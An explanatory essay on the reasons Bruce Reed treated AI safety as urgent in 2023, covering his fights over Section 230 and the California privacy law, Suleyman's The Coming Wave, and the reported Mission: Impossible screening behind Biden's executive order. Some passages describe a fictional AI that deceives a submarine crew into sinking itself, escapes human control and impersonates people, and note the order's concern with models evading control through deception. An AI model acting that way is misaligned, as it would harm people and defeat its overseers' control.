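# Why Bruce Reed Treated AI Safety as Urgent: The Reported Reasons

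## Reed's experience with social media and the lesson drawn from it, to 2023

Bruce Reed was White House deputy chief of staff for policy under President Joe Biden, and in 2023 he led the administration's work on artificial intelligence. It first produced the voluntary commitments, which were nonbinding safety promises from leading AI companies, and then an executive order, in which Biden gave instructions to federal agencies. Both came within a year of ChatGPT's release, which is quick for Washington. Reporters, and later Reed himself, have linked this speed to the government's slow response to social media, a book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, and alarm at what AI could already do. Social media is the earliest of these influences by about fifteen years.

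Reed was born in Idaho in 1960, earned a degree in English and worked in Washington for Senator Al Gore. He became President Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser, and Results for America's *Bruce Reed* lists the 1994 crime bill and the 1996 welfare law among the policies he oversaw. He was Vice President Biden's chief of staff from 2011 to 2013, then ran the Broad Foundation, a Los Angeles philanthropy, and worked in Biden's White House from 2021 to 2025. On Sidecar's podcast episode *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, recorded after he left office, Reed said he was not a tech expert, though he had worked on technology policy for a long time.

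### From the iPhone to the California privacy law

Reed dates his interest to the arrival of the iPhone in 2007. His children, now in their thirties, were getting to know the phone just as social media appeared. He told Sidecar that he and his wife struggled over when to say yes and when to say no, and came to see that parents of both parties had the same problem. He was recalling this many years later, and his employer campaigns on children and technology, so the account calls for some caution. But it fits well with his work between 2015 and 2020, which other people described before AI was a political issue.

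In those years he was senior adviser on technology policy at Common Sense Media, according to its *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025). The nonprofit rates films, programmes and apps for parents and lobbies for children's safety online. In that job he became involved in the fight over the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States. The law gives people the right to learn which companies receive what information about them, and to have that information deleted.

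The law began as a ballot initiative by Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, and the technology companies opposed it. Insurance Journal's *Top Biden Tech Advisor Is Critic of Internet Firms* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters report by Joseph Menn, gives the fullest account of Reed's role. Mactaggart told Reuters that Reed split Apple from the other companies by drafting language it could accept. That made the initiative a more credible threat, and the rest of the industry agreed to negotiate. Bob Hertzberg, the majority leader of the state senate, then drafted a last-minute bill that kept most of the initiative's force but let the companies try to soften it in later years. Hertzberg said that Reed was at the centre of the group that worked on the bill and that the initiative would not have happened without him.

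Mactaggart and Hertzberg were Reed's allies and spoke a few weeks after his candidate had won the presidency, so they had every reason to be generous. But the detail about Apple is specific enough to carry some weight. Mactaggart also said that Reed "wasn't an ideologue" and would not walk away from an imperfect deal. The White House took a somewhat similar approach to AI companies in 2023, relying on promises they could accept, backed by talk of legislation.

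### The case against Section 230

Reed also targeted Section 230, the provision of the 1996 Communications Decency Act that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Common Sense Media's *The Internet's "Safe Harbor" Is Not Safe for Kids* (2019) had already criticized the provision while Reed was advising the group. Reed and James Steyer, the nonprofit's founder, went further in a chapter for *Which Side of History?*, an anthology on technology and democracy published in October 2020. The news site Protocol ran the chapter as an opinion piece that December.

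Techdirt's *Biden's Top Tech Advisor Trots Out Dangerous Ideas For 'Reforming' Section 230* reprinted long extracts from Reed and Steyer's argument in order to attack it. In the 1990s, a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable in the way a newspaper is because it had set standards for what users posted. A company therefore took on more legal risk by trying to keep its service clean. Congress wrote Section 230 to protect such companies. According to Reed and Steyer, later court rulings stretched the protection to cover platforms that did little or nothing to enforce their own standards. They argued that the platforms saved billions while Section 230 "hurts our kids and is doing possibly irreparable damage to our democracy."

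Reed and Steyer proposed three remedies, each more severe than the last. Congress could withdraw immunity for particular wrongs, as it did in 2018 for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking and might do for revenge porn. It could grant immunity only to platforms that make reasonable efforts to moderate. Or, better still in their view, it could throw out Section 230 and start over. They wanted to replace it with something like the rule that polluters pay, under which a platform would be responsible for any content it earned money from, including harmful posts it sold advertisements beside. Wyrich, in *Biden’s deputy chief of staff pick wants Section 230 repealed*, reported both the call to start over and the milder options.

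Techdirt's reply was scathing, and parts of it are strong. Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators, so it was wrong to portray the company as doing nothing. Nobody can fully police an open platform, and heavier liability would favour the few companies rich enough to bear it. After the 2018 change on sex trafficking, Craigslist shut its dating section, which removed a competitor to Facebook's new dating service. *Repealing Section 230 Won’t Protect Kids Online*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, concedes more than Techdirt did. It accepts that platforms spent years designing products that predictably expose children to harm, but argues that repeal would leave the most dangerous designs largely untouched. That argument counts against Reed's remedy more than his diagnosis. Reed's essay is useful here mainly because it shows that, two years before ChatGPT, he had argued in print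 that powerful consumer technology without rules was a danger to children.

He also expected the rules to come soon. At the book's online launch in December 2020, he said it was "long past time" to hold the big platforms accountable, as the law does publishers and broadcasters. ITPro's *Biden team signals president-elect may target Section 230 and data privacy* reports his prediction that the political world would act on privacy "sooner or later - and probably sooner". But Biden was still asking Congress to limit the collection of personal data in October 2023, and Section 230 outlasted his presidency. The Cato Institute (2026) published a defence of it thirty years after it took effect. Reed spent four years in the White House while neither effort succeeded. That very likely influenced his view of how fast to move on AI, though this is an inference from his record.

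### From ChatGPT to the executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reed told Sidecar that some national security staff had already been worrying about AI, but that most people in the White House had not seen it coming.

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Biden dropped in. The White House readout (2023) lists Reed among ten administration participants, including Harris. The talks covered how open the companies should be about their systems, how to check that those systems were safe, and how to protect them from attack.

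The voluntary commitments followed on 21 July, when seven companies signed up: the four from May, plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection AI. Smith (2023), in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, lists Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, among the company leaders in the room. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, grouped the promises under safety, security and trust. The companies would test their systems before release, guard their models against cyber threats, and label content that AI had made or altered. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the pledges had no clear benchmarks and that the White House could give no timeline for checks. Reed told Axios (2023) in an interview that government was "going to have to do a lot more".

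Biden signed the executive order on 30 October, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. It required the leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards. The Commerce Department was to issue guidance on watermarking AI-made text, images or sound so that people can recognise them. Agencies had between 90 and 365 days to carry out their parts. In a statement, Reed called the order "the next step in an aggressive strategy" (The Washington Times, 2023).

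### Biden's view and Reed's

The best-known statement of the social media lesson comes from the Associated Press on the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, wrote that in Biden's view the government had been "late to address the risks of social media", and that young Americans were now struggling with related mental health problems. Just before this passage, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and that the staff had to keep up with the technology or outrun it.

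Both passages are about Biden, not Reed. The sentence on social media paraphrases the president's opinion, with no quotation or named source, and Zients relayed Biden's instruction on pace. AP did interview Reed for the same story, but his quoted remarks don't mention social media. They describe how Biden reacted to AI, including voice cloning, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording. The AP report is therefore good evidence that the White House was linking AI and social media in October 2023, but only indirect evidence of what motivated Reed.

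The evidence for Biden is better, because it is in his own words and dates from months earlier. On 4 April 2023, in *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, he said that social media had shown "the harm that powerful technologies can do without the right safeguards", and spoke of its effect on young people's mental health. He used almost the same sentence on 20 June, in *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks*, and again when he announced the voluntary commitments. His point differs slightly from AP's version, which was about lateness rather than missing safeguards.

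It is hard to tell whether the line began with Biden or with Reed. Reed oversaw policy development in the White House and, given that job and his history, could easily have supplied it. But Biden had his own quarrel with the platforms. In January 2020, some nine months before Reed's chapter came out, he told the New York Times that Section 230 should be revoked immediately. Reed's privacy work in California predated that interview. Most likely, the two men already agreed. Reed has himself compared social media and AI since leaving office.

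### The argument, and the cost of acting early

The reasoning is that social media companies signed up much of the public before anyone knew what the effects would be. The harms appeared later, above all among teenagers. By then the companies were rich, people relied on them and the law protected them, so Congress struggled to write rules and mostly failed. AI is also spreading quickly. If the government waits until the damage is plain, it will again face companies it can no longer easily constrain, so it should set rules early.

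Others shared Reed and Biden's view. In April 2023, *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, warned against another age of self-regulation. It also noted that, unlike with social media, prominent researchers and executives who had developed AI were already warning about it. If anything, this strengthens the argument, since it gives the government less excuse for waiting.

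The history complicates this lesson. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, years before Facebook existed and while Reed was working in the Clinton White House. It was an early rule, but it was an exemption. In *The Urgent Task of Reforming Section 230*, Gephardt and Wamp count it among the votes they most regret from their years in Congress. They were legislating for an internet of email, simple websites and basic search engines, and could not imagine what it would become. Their regret supports Reed's complaint about the platforms, but it also shows how badly legislators can misjudge a technology when they write its rules early.

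Opponents of early regulation also argue that it holds back industry. At a March 2024 House hearing on "White House overreach on AI", Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, contrasted the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which kept regulation light, with the heavy mandates of Europe, which he said had regulated itself into last place (Thierer, 2024). On this view, the slowness to regulate that Biden regretted helped build the American internet industry, and rules written before anyone knows the harms will mostly stop people from building useful things. The objection is especially awkward for Reed because he served in the Clinton administration.

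The usual reply is that waiting also does harm, and that the harm appears when it is too late to do much about it. A former policy official at Twitter and Meta, writing in Fortune (2025), recalled that the platforms had become "too big, too embedded, too essential" by the time governments tried to regulate them. This is one insider's judgement, and it doesn't show that earlier rules would have been good.

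The White House's actions provide a better answer. When a reporter asked Biden in April 2023 whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be." Someone who believes that has good reason to ask companies for their test results, because the results help to settle the question and asking is far less burdensome than a ban or a licensing system. Thierer's objection has much more force against European-style mandates than against a duty to report. But the light approach lacked permanence. Zients had told Axios in July that making the government's actions last would take legislation, and Congress had not passed any when the next administration repealed the order.

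## Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave and the report that Reed read it, September 2023

Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* went on sale on 5 September 2023, between the voluntary commitments and the executive order. Press accounts that year reported that Reed had read it and that it added to his urgency about AI. Their exact wording could not be checked, and no independent confirmation is known. It is therefore unclear when Reed read the book, how closely he read it, or what struck him in it. Much of the book's argument would worry someone in his job.

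### Suleyman's position in 2023

Suleyman had spent thirteen years building the technology he was warning about. In 2010 he founded DeepMind, an AI company in London, with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and in 2019 he moved to a policy job at Google's parent company. He left in 2022 to start Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, by the week the book came out Inflection had raised over a billion dollars and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Its product was Pi, a chatbot meant to offer emotional support as well as practical help.

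As Inflection's chief executive, Suleyman had joined the July commitments at the White House. If Reed read the book, he was reading advice on AI from the head of a company that Reed's policy covered.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, pressed him on why he was calling for ways to slow down while Inflection, the company he ran, planned to train models ten or a hundred times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Suleyman answered that other companies would build such models whatever he did, and that taking part had given him a seat at the White House, where he could push for safety. Any AI company could say the same, so his answer does little to justify Inflection's plans. He was more candid about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He wanted limits on releasing far more powerful ones in future, and admitted that this was "a bit of a total conflict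 of interest" for someone selling a closed model.

But Suleyman also wanted Congress to turn some of the voluntary commitments into law, starting with audits of how large each company's models were. His support for rules that would also have bound Inflection suggests that he meant what he wrote. It doesn't prove that he was disinterested, because a company with a billion dollars can afford to comply more easily than a small rival can.

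### Why AI would be hard to control

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, a British writer and publisher who helped him write the book, write that almost every important technology has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread widely. They expect the same of AI and of synthetic biology, which means designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones. They use "containment" to mean keeping such technologies under control, including by monitoring them, restricting them and, if necessary, shutting them down.

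In the first chapter, Suleyman describes a university seminar on the risks of technology that he attended shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. A professor said that machines for printing DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage, and concluded that one person probably already had "the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience protested that diseases that deadly must be difficult to create, and that someone could surely secure the machines and the databases. Then they all went out to dinner. Suleyman tells the story to show how people avoid conclusions they dislike, but he doesn't name the professor or answer the audience's sensible objections in the chapter.

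Suleyman and Bhaskar then name four features that make these technologies harder to contain than earlier ones:

- **Asymmetry.** A cheap tool can let a few people harm a great many, and attack becomes easier than defence. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, recounts the book's example from 2022, in which Ukrainian software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers attached small explosives to drones and forced a Russian retreat. An engineered pathogen could give a terrorist a similar advantage.
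- **Hyper-evolution.** The technology improves so quickly that a rule written for one generation may not fit the next.
- **Omni-use.** The same system has countless uses, good and bad. In August 2023 Suleyman told PBS (2023) that he had seen experiments in which people used language models as coaches for developing bioweapons. The ability to coach a biology student is much the same ability.
- **Autonomy.** Systems increasingly act without human direction, so even their makers may not foresee what they will do.

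Each feature makes the others worse. AI is useful for almost everything, so governments can't ban the dangerous part without losing much of the benefit. It also changes quickly, which leaves them little time to find a better rule. And a rule that works almost everywhere may still fail, because a small group could do enormous damage.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who appeared with Suleyman on PBS, contrasted AI with the atom bomb. A bomb requires scarce materials and great expertise, so in practice only governments could build one, and the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate limits. With AI, he said, the danger might come from anyone with a smartphone or a decent computer. This was mainly a warning about the future. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the open release of Meta's Llama 2 model had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe, but he worried about models hundreds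 or thousands of times larger, which he thought were only a few years away.

### The threat to the state

Much of the book is about how AI and synthetic biology would affect governments. Citizens allow the state a monopoly on force and in return expect it to keep order, provide services and limit the harm from new technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect the two technologies to strain this bargain through new forms of violence, misinformation, lost jobs and catastrophic accidents. They expect the state to grow weaker just when people most need it to control the technology.

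Governments might respond with mass surveillance, which would be its own kind of disaster. They might also try to ban the technology, but Suleyman doubts that any country would give up something so valuable, and he thinks societies that stop innovating tend to collapse. He calls this the dilemma. He proposes a "narrow path" that avoids both the catastrophe openness allows and a police state built to prevent it.

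Suleyman chose this approach with officials in mind. He told 80,000 Hours that talk of superintelligent machines taking over had put policymakers off for years because it sounded speculative. National security officials were more receptive when he talked about criminals and hostile groups misusing AI. So in the book he tried to present the subject as a question about the stability of the nation-state. This makes the report that Reed read the book more plausible, since Suleyman was writing for people like him.

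In the same interview, Suleyman said that social media had given anyone the reach of a newspaper without the accountability that publishers had once faced. Reed had made almost the same complaint about Section 230 in 2020. Because he already believed that Washington had let the platforms escape responsibility, he probably needed little persuading that the same could happen with AI.

### What Suleyman asked of governments

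The last part of the book sets out ten steps toward containment, starting with the technology itself and working outward to international treaties. The first is a research programme on AI safety comparable to the Apollo programme. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Coming Wave* (2023), highlights one of the programme's aims, a "bulletproof off switch" for every AI system. Several steps are for the people who build AI. Companies should pursue more than profit, laboratories should admit their failures, and critics should help with the engineering. Suleyman also wants a mass movement that demands controls. The final step is to keep balancing openness against control, because no single measure will solve the problem for good.

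Others depend largely on governments:

- **Audits.** Outside experts would test AI systems and check what they can do.
- **Choke points.** Advanced AI needs specialised chips, so controlling their supply can buy time. Washington had already restricted sales to China in 2022.
- **Expertise and licences.** Governments would learn enough about AI to regulate it sensibly, and companies would need a licence to build the most sophisticated systems.
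- **Treaties.** Countries would agree to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. On PBS, Suleyman described an international panel with access to the largest laboratories, which would look for weaknesses in their models and share what it found.

The audits resemble the safety testing in the July commitments and the executive order. But Reed and other officials had already discussed such checks with AI companies in May, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the book influenced them. The administration also did not adopt Suleyman's stronger proposal, which was to require a licence to build the most advanced systems.

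Suleyman was not confident that regulation would be enough. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes his description of faith in "deft regulation" as "the classic pessimism-averse answer", a way to dismiss the problem. He wrote that governments were already struggling with declining trust, inequality and polarised politics. SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave* also reports his view that regulators move too slowly to keep pace.

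This leaves a gap in the argument, because needing containment doesn't make it achievable. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". Peggy Kurkowski, reviewing the book in BookBrowse's *Summary and Reviews of The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, said the repeated "must" left her less than hopeful. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* nevertheless judged the ten steps generally sensible. That seems right if the aim is more modest, since audits and chip controls can make a disaster less likely without making it impossible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman similarly described safety measures as making things as hard as possible for bad actors. An official would find that a more useful standard than complete containment.

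### Whether dwelling on the risks does harm

Strategic Studies Quarterly called The Coming Wave overly alarmist and repetitive. Mitcham and Fuchs wrote that professional historians of technology would find the image of a wave simplistic. Their criticism matters because much of Suleyman's argument depends on that image. If every technology spreads like a wave, containment looks hopeless. The charge of alarmism is harder to judge. Suleyman predicted in 2023 that AI would reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years, and that prediction seems much less rash at the end of 2026 than it did then.

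Reid Hoffman had raised a more practical objection while Suleyman was still writing. In a review reproduced on the P2P Foundation's *Coming Wave* page, Hoffman recalled warning him that a focus on risk might do more harm than good. He reasoned that most people knew less than Suleyman about the benefits of AI and might panic, and that there was already plenty of speculation about robot takeovers and human obsolescence. Hoffman was Suleyman's business partner and had a financial interest in public confidence in AI, but he still praised the book as the best-informed assessment of AI risk he had read.

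Hoffman wrote that Suleyman felt obliged to set out the risks as clearly as he could, as part of getting to a good future with AI. Suleyman gives another reason in the book. Some years after founding DeepMind, he told a dozen leading technology founders and executives that AI threatened privacy and jobs and could lead to new cyberweapons. He ended with a picture of an angry mob from *The Simpsons* and the warning that "the pitchforks are coming". His audience was unmoved. He came to believe that secure and powerful people tend to dismiss very bad possibilities because they find them unpleasant, a habit he calls pessimism aversion. This would mean that the people best placed to prevent a disaster hear too little about it.

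That is a fair reason to write the book, but it doesn't fully answer Hoffman. Pessimism aversion may explain why some people ignore a warning, but it can't show that the warning is correct, and it makes it too easy to treat honest doubt as a lack of courage. Suleyman and Bhaskar also argue that even a slim chance of catastrophe demands urgent attention. That is true, but an official still needs to know how slim the chance is and what the precautions would cost. Hoffman's concern, like Thierer's objection to early regulation, is strongest against drastic rules.

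### The report tested by date

The timing limits how much the book could have influenced Reed, since the July commitments came more than six weeks before publication. According to Smith, Biden also said on 21 July that he would continue to take executive action "in the weeks ahead". Reed could have read the book before Biden signed the executive order, nearly eight weeks after publication, but the White House had decided to act well before the book came out.

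Reed could have seen an early copy. Publishers Weekly reviewed the book on 14 July, a week before the White House ceremony, so copies were already circulating. Inflection was dealing with the administration that month, and Suleyman could have given a copy to an official, but there is no evidence that he did. A copy received in July would still have arrived after the May meeting.

Reed may also have encountered Suleyman's argument outside the book. Suleyman wrote that he had been making it behind closed doors for a decade, and in 2023 he was also making it in public. He called for "strong governments and proactive intervention" in an NPR interview that KALW (2023) published on 11 October, less than three weeks before the order.

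The book may therefore have added to Reed's urgency, but it almost certainly didn't start it. Reed doesn't mention Suleyman or the book in his later account to Sidecar of how the White House came to act on AI, but this is only weak evidence against the report, since nobody asked him what he had been reading. There is better evidence that the White House influenced the book. In the 2025 edition, Suleyman lists Biden's executive order among the positive steps governments have taken, according to a review by MFDF (2026), an association of mutual fund directors.

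## The Camp David film and the fears AP reported in October 2023

AP's story of 30 October 2023, in which Zients recalled Biden's demand for speed, also describes a weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. That weekend, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, a spy film starring Tom Cruise. Within days, several websites said the film had helped bring about the executive order, which goes well beyond what AP reported.

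The film's villain is the Entity, an AI that becomes sentient and escapes human control. In the opening minutes it tricks the crew of a new Russian submarine into sinking their own vessel with a torpedo, killing everyone aboard. It then disappears into the world's computer networks, while governments compete to control it. Later it breaks into the heroes' communications and impersonates one of them, which leads Cruise's character into a fight.

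### Reed's remark

Reed told AP that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film, "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI going wrong. The remark is loosely worded, but "plenty more" makes sense only if Biden was worried before the film began. Boak and O'Brien used it in the same way. After a long account of Biden's official meetings, they told the story to show that AI was "seemingly inescapable" for him even when he was relaxing.

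The remark also describes Biden's state of mind. Reed watched the same film, but AP did not report what he thought of it. He is the only witness AP named, and he was speaking for a White House that wanted to present the president as engaged with a new technology. These are reasons to treat the remark as a light comment from a loyal aide, but not to doubt that the two men watched the film.

In the same interview, Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", which suggests that alarm was common among the people around the president. He then called voice cloning "incredible and terrifying", which is the closest the AP story comes to showing what frightened Reed himself.

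### What alarmed Biden

Reed's list of what Biden had seen was mostly fakery. It included AI images of Biden and his dog, bad poetry, and voice cloning that could turn three seconds of speech into "an entire fake conversation". In his *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" He began to say that such an imitation could fool your family, then corrected himself and said it could fool you.

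The early version of the AP story, which Fortune carried on the morning of the signing, also reported that Biden wanted to protect older Americans from phone scammers who used AI to sound like someone they loved. This worry was more practical, since scammers could already do this in 2023 without an AI going rogue.

Biden had spent months hearing about AI by then. His science advisers devoted two meetings to it, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. In May he told technology executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also reported on 20 June that top officials were meeting two or three times a week and wanted commitments from companies. That day Biden met outside experts and campaigners at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, including Jim Steyer, who had written the chapter on Section 230 with Reed. AP reported that Biden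 told the advocates to take as long as they needed. His meeting with aides on 26 October to review the final order was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70.

He also heard good news. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI could help explain the origins of the universe. Another scientist showed how it could model extreme floods, now that climate change has made past records a poorer guide. The order reflected some of this optimism, for example in measures to make it easier for foreign AI researchers to get visas.

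Politics played a part too. AP reported that labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to address existing harms, such as mistaken arrests linked to facial recognition. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the order's measures on housing and workplace discrimination but said the order "essentially kicks the can down the road" on police use of AI, according to a fuller copy of the AP story, *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards* (2023).

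### What the order did about these fears

AP directly linked one fear to a policy. In the early version of the story, Boak and O'Brien wrote that Biden made labelling and watermarking a priority because of the threat from false images and sounds. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to label AI-made content, detect it and trace its origin. The department then had 180 days to write guidance. After that, the White House budget office was to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own material.

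These provisions did not require private companies to watermark anything. Biden nevertheless told his audience that, thanks to the order, people who heard a loved one's voice on the phone would "know it's really you". That was far too hopeful, because fraudsters have good reason to use tools that leave no watermark, and few people could check for one during a call. Labelling is more useful for images and recordings from companies that want the public to trust them.

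The duty to share safety test results was much firmer. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that he said the government uses "in the most urgent of moments", such as wartime mobilisation. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers would have to report:

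- their plans for training such models;
- how they protected the models from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Biden said companies would have to prove that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, but the order only required companies to report their results and gave officials no power to block a release.

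No source offers evidence that this duty came from the film. AP did not connect them, and Biden didn't mention the film at the signing, where he said the tests were needed to protect national security and public safety. The order does recall the Entity when it lists the ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers that could make a model "dual-use", along with help in making weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. But the drafters hardly needed the film to think of that danger, since, according to Suleyman, policymakers had heard such warnings for years.

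President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), less than fifteen months after it was issued. Later that month, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

### How the film became a cause

Other outlets soon presented the anecdote as an explanation. ComicBook.com went furthest, writing in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* that Biden "was inspired to issue such an order" after watching the film. The A.V. Club quoted Reed's remark, but its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, is hard to reconcile with it.

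Fortune carried AP's original story, then published a bolder version of its own two days later. Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The facts they acknowledged further down leave little support for the headline: nobody knew when Biden had watched the film, the order had been months in the making, and he was already impressed and alarmed by AI.

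Military.com made a similar claim and attributed it to Reed. Keller (2023), in *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security*, wrote that a White House official had said the film "in part inspired" Biden's latest effort on AI, and that the screening had "particularly alarmed" the president. Reed's quoted words include neither claim, and he used "terrifying" only about voice cloning. Keller also came closest to linking the film with the safety-testing duty, writing that Biden's concerns "culminated" in the order and then describing the duty, but he offered no evidence beyond the AP interview.

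GameSpot's *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Increased President Biden's Worries About AI* stayed closer to what Reed had said, since "increased" implies that Biden was already worried. But it called Reed the White House chief of staff, which was Zients's job, and so made the source of the anecdote sound more senior than he was. Reed was a deputy chief of staff, and the White House used that title in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) when he convened its AI council the following January.

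Some writers were more careful. Popverse suggested only a "slight influence". Kilander (2023) had a dramatic headline, *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night*, but kept AP's point that fake images and audio had led Biden to push for labelling.

AP may have contributed to the confusion. When it updated its story after the signing, it kept the film but cut the sentences about watermarking, scams targeting older people and the scientists. Anyone working from the later version would have seen the anecdote but not AP's clearest explanation of how a fear had become a policy. All these articles rely on the same interview with Reed, so they don't corroborate one another.

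### The dates

The film opened in the United States on 12 July 2023, nine days before the voluntary commitments. AP did not say which weekend Biden watched it. It may have been the first weekend after the release, because The American Presidency Project's *Pool Reports of July 16, 2023* list Reed among those travelling with Biden when he returned to the White House that Sunday. This is only a guess, since nobody has linked that trip to the film.

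Even the earliest plausible date for the screening is too late for the film to have started the policy. Biden had warned publicly about AI in April and met the chief executives in May, and his staff were already seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies by 20 June, the day after the film's world premiere in Rome. Those commitments already covered safety testing and labelling. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the labelling could take the form of watermarking, and Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a law firm's summary, also lists sharing information on risks with governments. According to the White House fact sheet of 21 July, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an executive order was already in development.

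The main change between July and October was that some of the promises became legal duties. The White House had planned binding measures all along. When eight more companies signed up on 12 September, it described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" (White House, 2023). Biden could still have seen the film between July and October, and it could have made him keener on binding rules.

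### Whether the film could have mattered

Fiction has influenced a president before. Keller recounts an episode from *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. In June 1983, at Camp David, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a young hacker breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

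The film could have strengthened Biden's commitment to a policy that others had begun, because it made a danger easy to picture. A crew deceived into sinking its own submarine is easier to remember than an abstract briefing on loss of control. The Entity's impersonation of a colleague also resembles the voice cloning that had already unsettled Biden. A president who has seen such things dramatised may ask sharper questions or let a meeting run longer.

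But Reagan's case is persuasive because there is a trail from the film to his question, then to Vessey's answer and the directive. Nobody has reported a similar trail for Biden. He is not known to have asked an adviser about the Entity or ordered any work because of it, and his staff were already dealing with AI before the film opened. Vividness is also a poor guide to risk. Screenwriters choose dangers that make good scenes, so they would pick a sinking submarine over a phone scam that empties a pensioner's bank account, even though the scam was far more likely in 2023.

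The film explains even less of Reed's urgency about AI safety, because he had attended the May meeting with the AI companies' chief executives ten weeks before the film opened in American cinemas.

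## What Reed has said since leaving the White House, 2025 to 2026

Reed left the White House in January 2025 and has since talked about the administration's AI work in several interviews. In these he speaks for himself, whereas most of the 2023 accounts came through reporters and described Biden's fears. But he now works for an organisation that campaigns on AI and children, which may affect what he remembers or chooses to stress.

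Reed gave his fullest account in an undated episode of the Sidecar podcast. He spoke of OpenAI's Sora video app and a California law on social media warning labels as brand new, so he probably recorded it in autumn 2025. The show is weekly, and counting forward from an episode about an OpenAI conference that October suggests this one was published around the end of January 2026. The software-generated transcript contains errors, such as "Dariyama Dey" for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Reed's meaning is usually clear, but individual words may be wrong.

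### Deepfakes and trust

Reed told Sidecar that ChatGPT surprised most of the industry and most of the White House, and that Biden got involved quickly. Deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of real people, "scared the heck out of him" because governments and societies run on trust.

This fits what AP reported in 2023 about Biden and voice cloning, but Reed was the main witness both times, so the match shows that he is consistent without independently confirming the story. He was close enough to Biden to know, and he is still loyal to him. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), part of an inquiry into Biden's health, he recalled sitting next to Biden in a campaign van for 400 or 500 miles a day. He also said he had seen Biden as recently as that June, at one of the former president's meetings with old advisers.

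Reed shares the fear. When Sidecar asked what people should prepare for over the next year or two, he said, "I continue to worry most about the loss of trust". The word "continue" suggests an older worry, though he didn't say when it began. He thought Sora might bring deepfakes to wide public attention, because it let people make deceptive videos with little effort. In an April 2025 Mashable interview, which Creative Collaboration's *Kids and AI* (2025) reproduces, he had called AI "exciting, amazing, sometimes terrifying", echoing his 2023 remark about voice cloning. He also said America should lead the world in stopping deepfakes.

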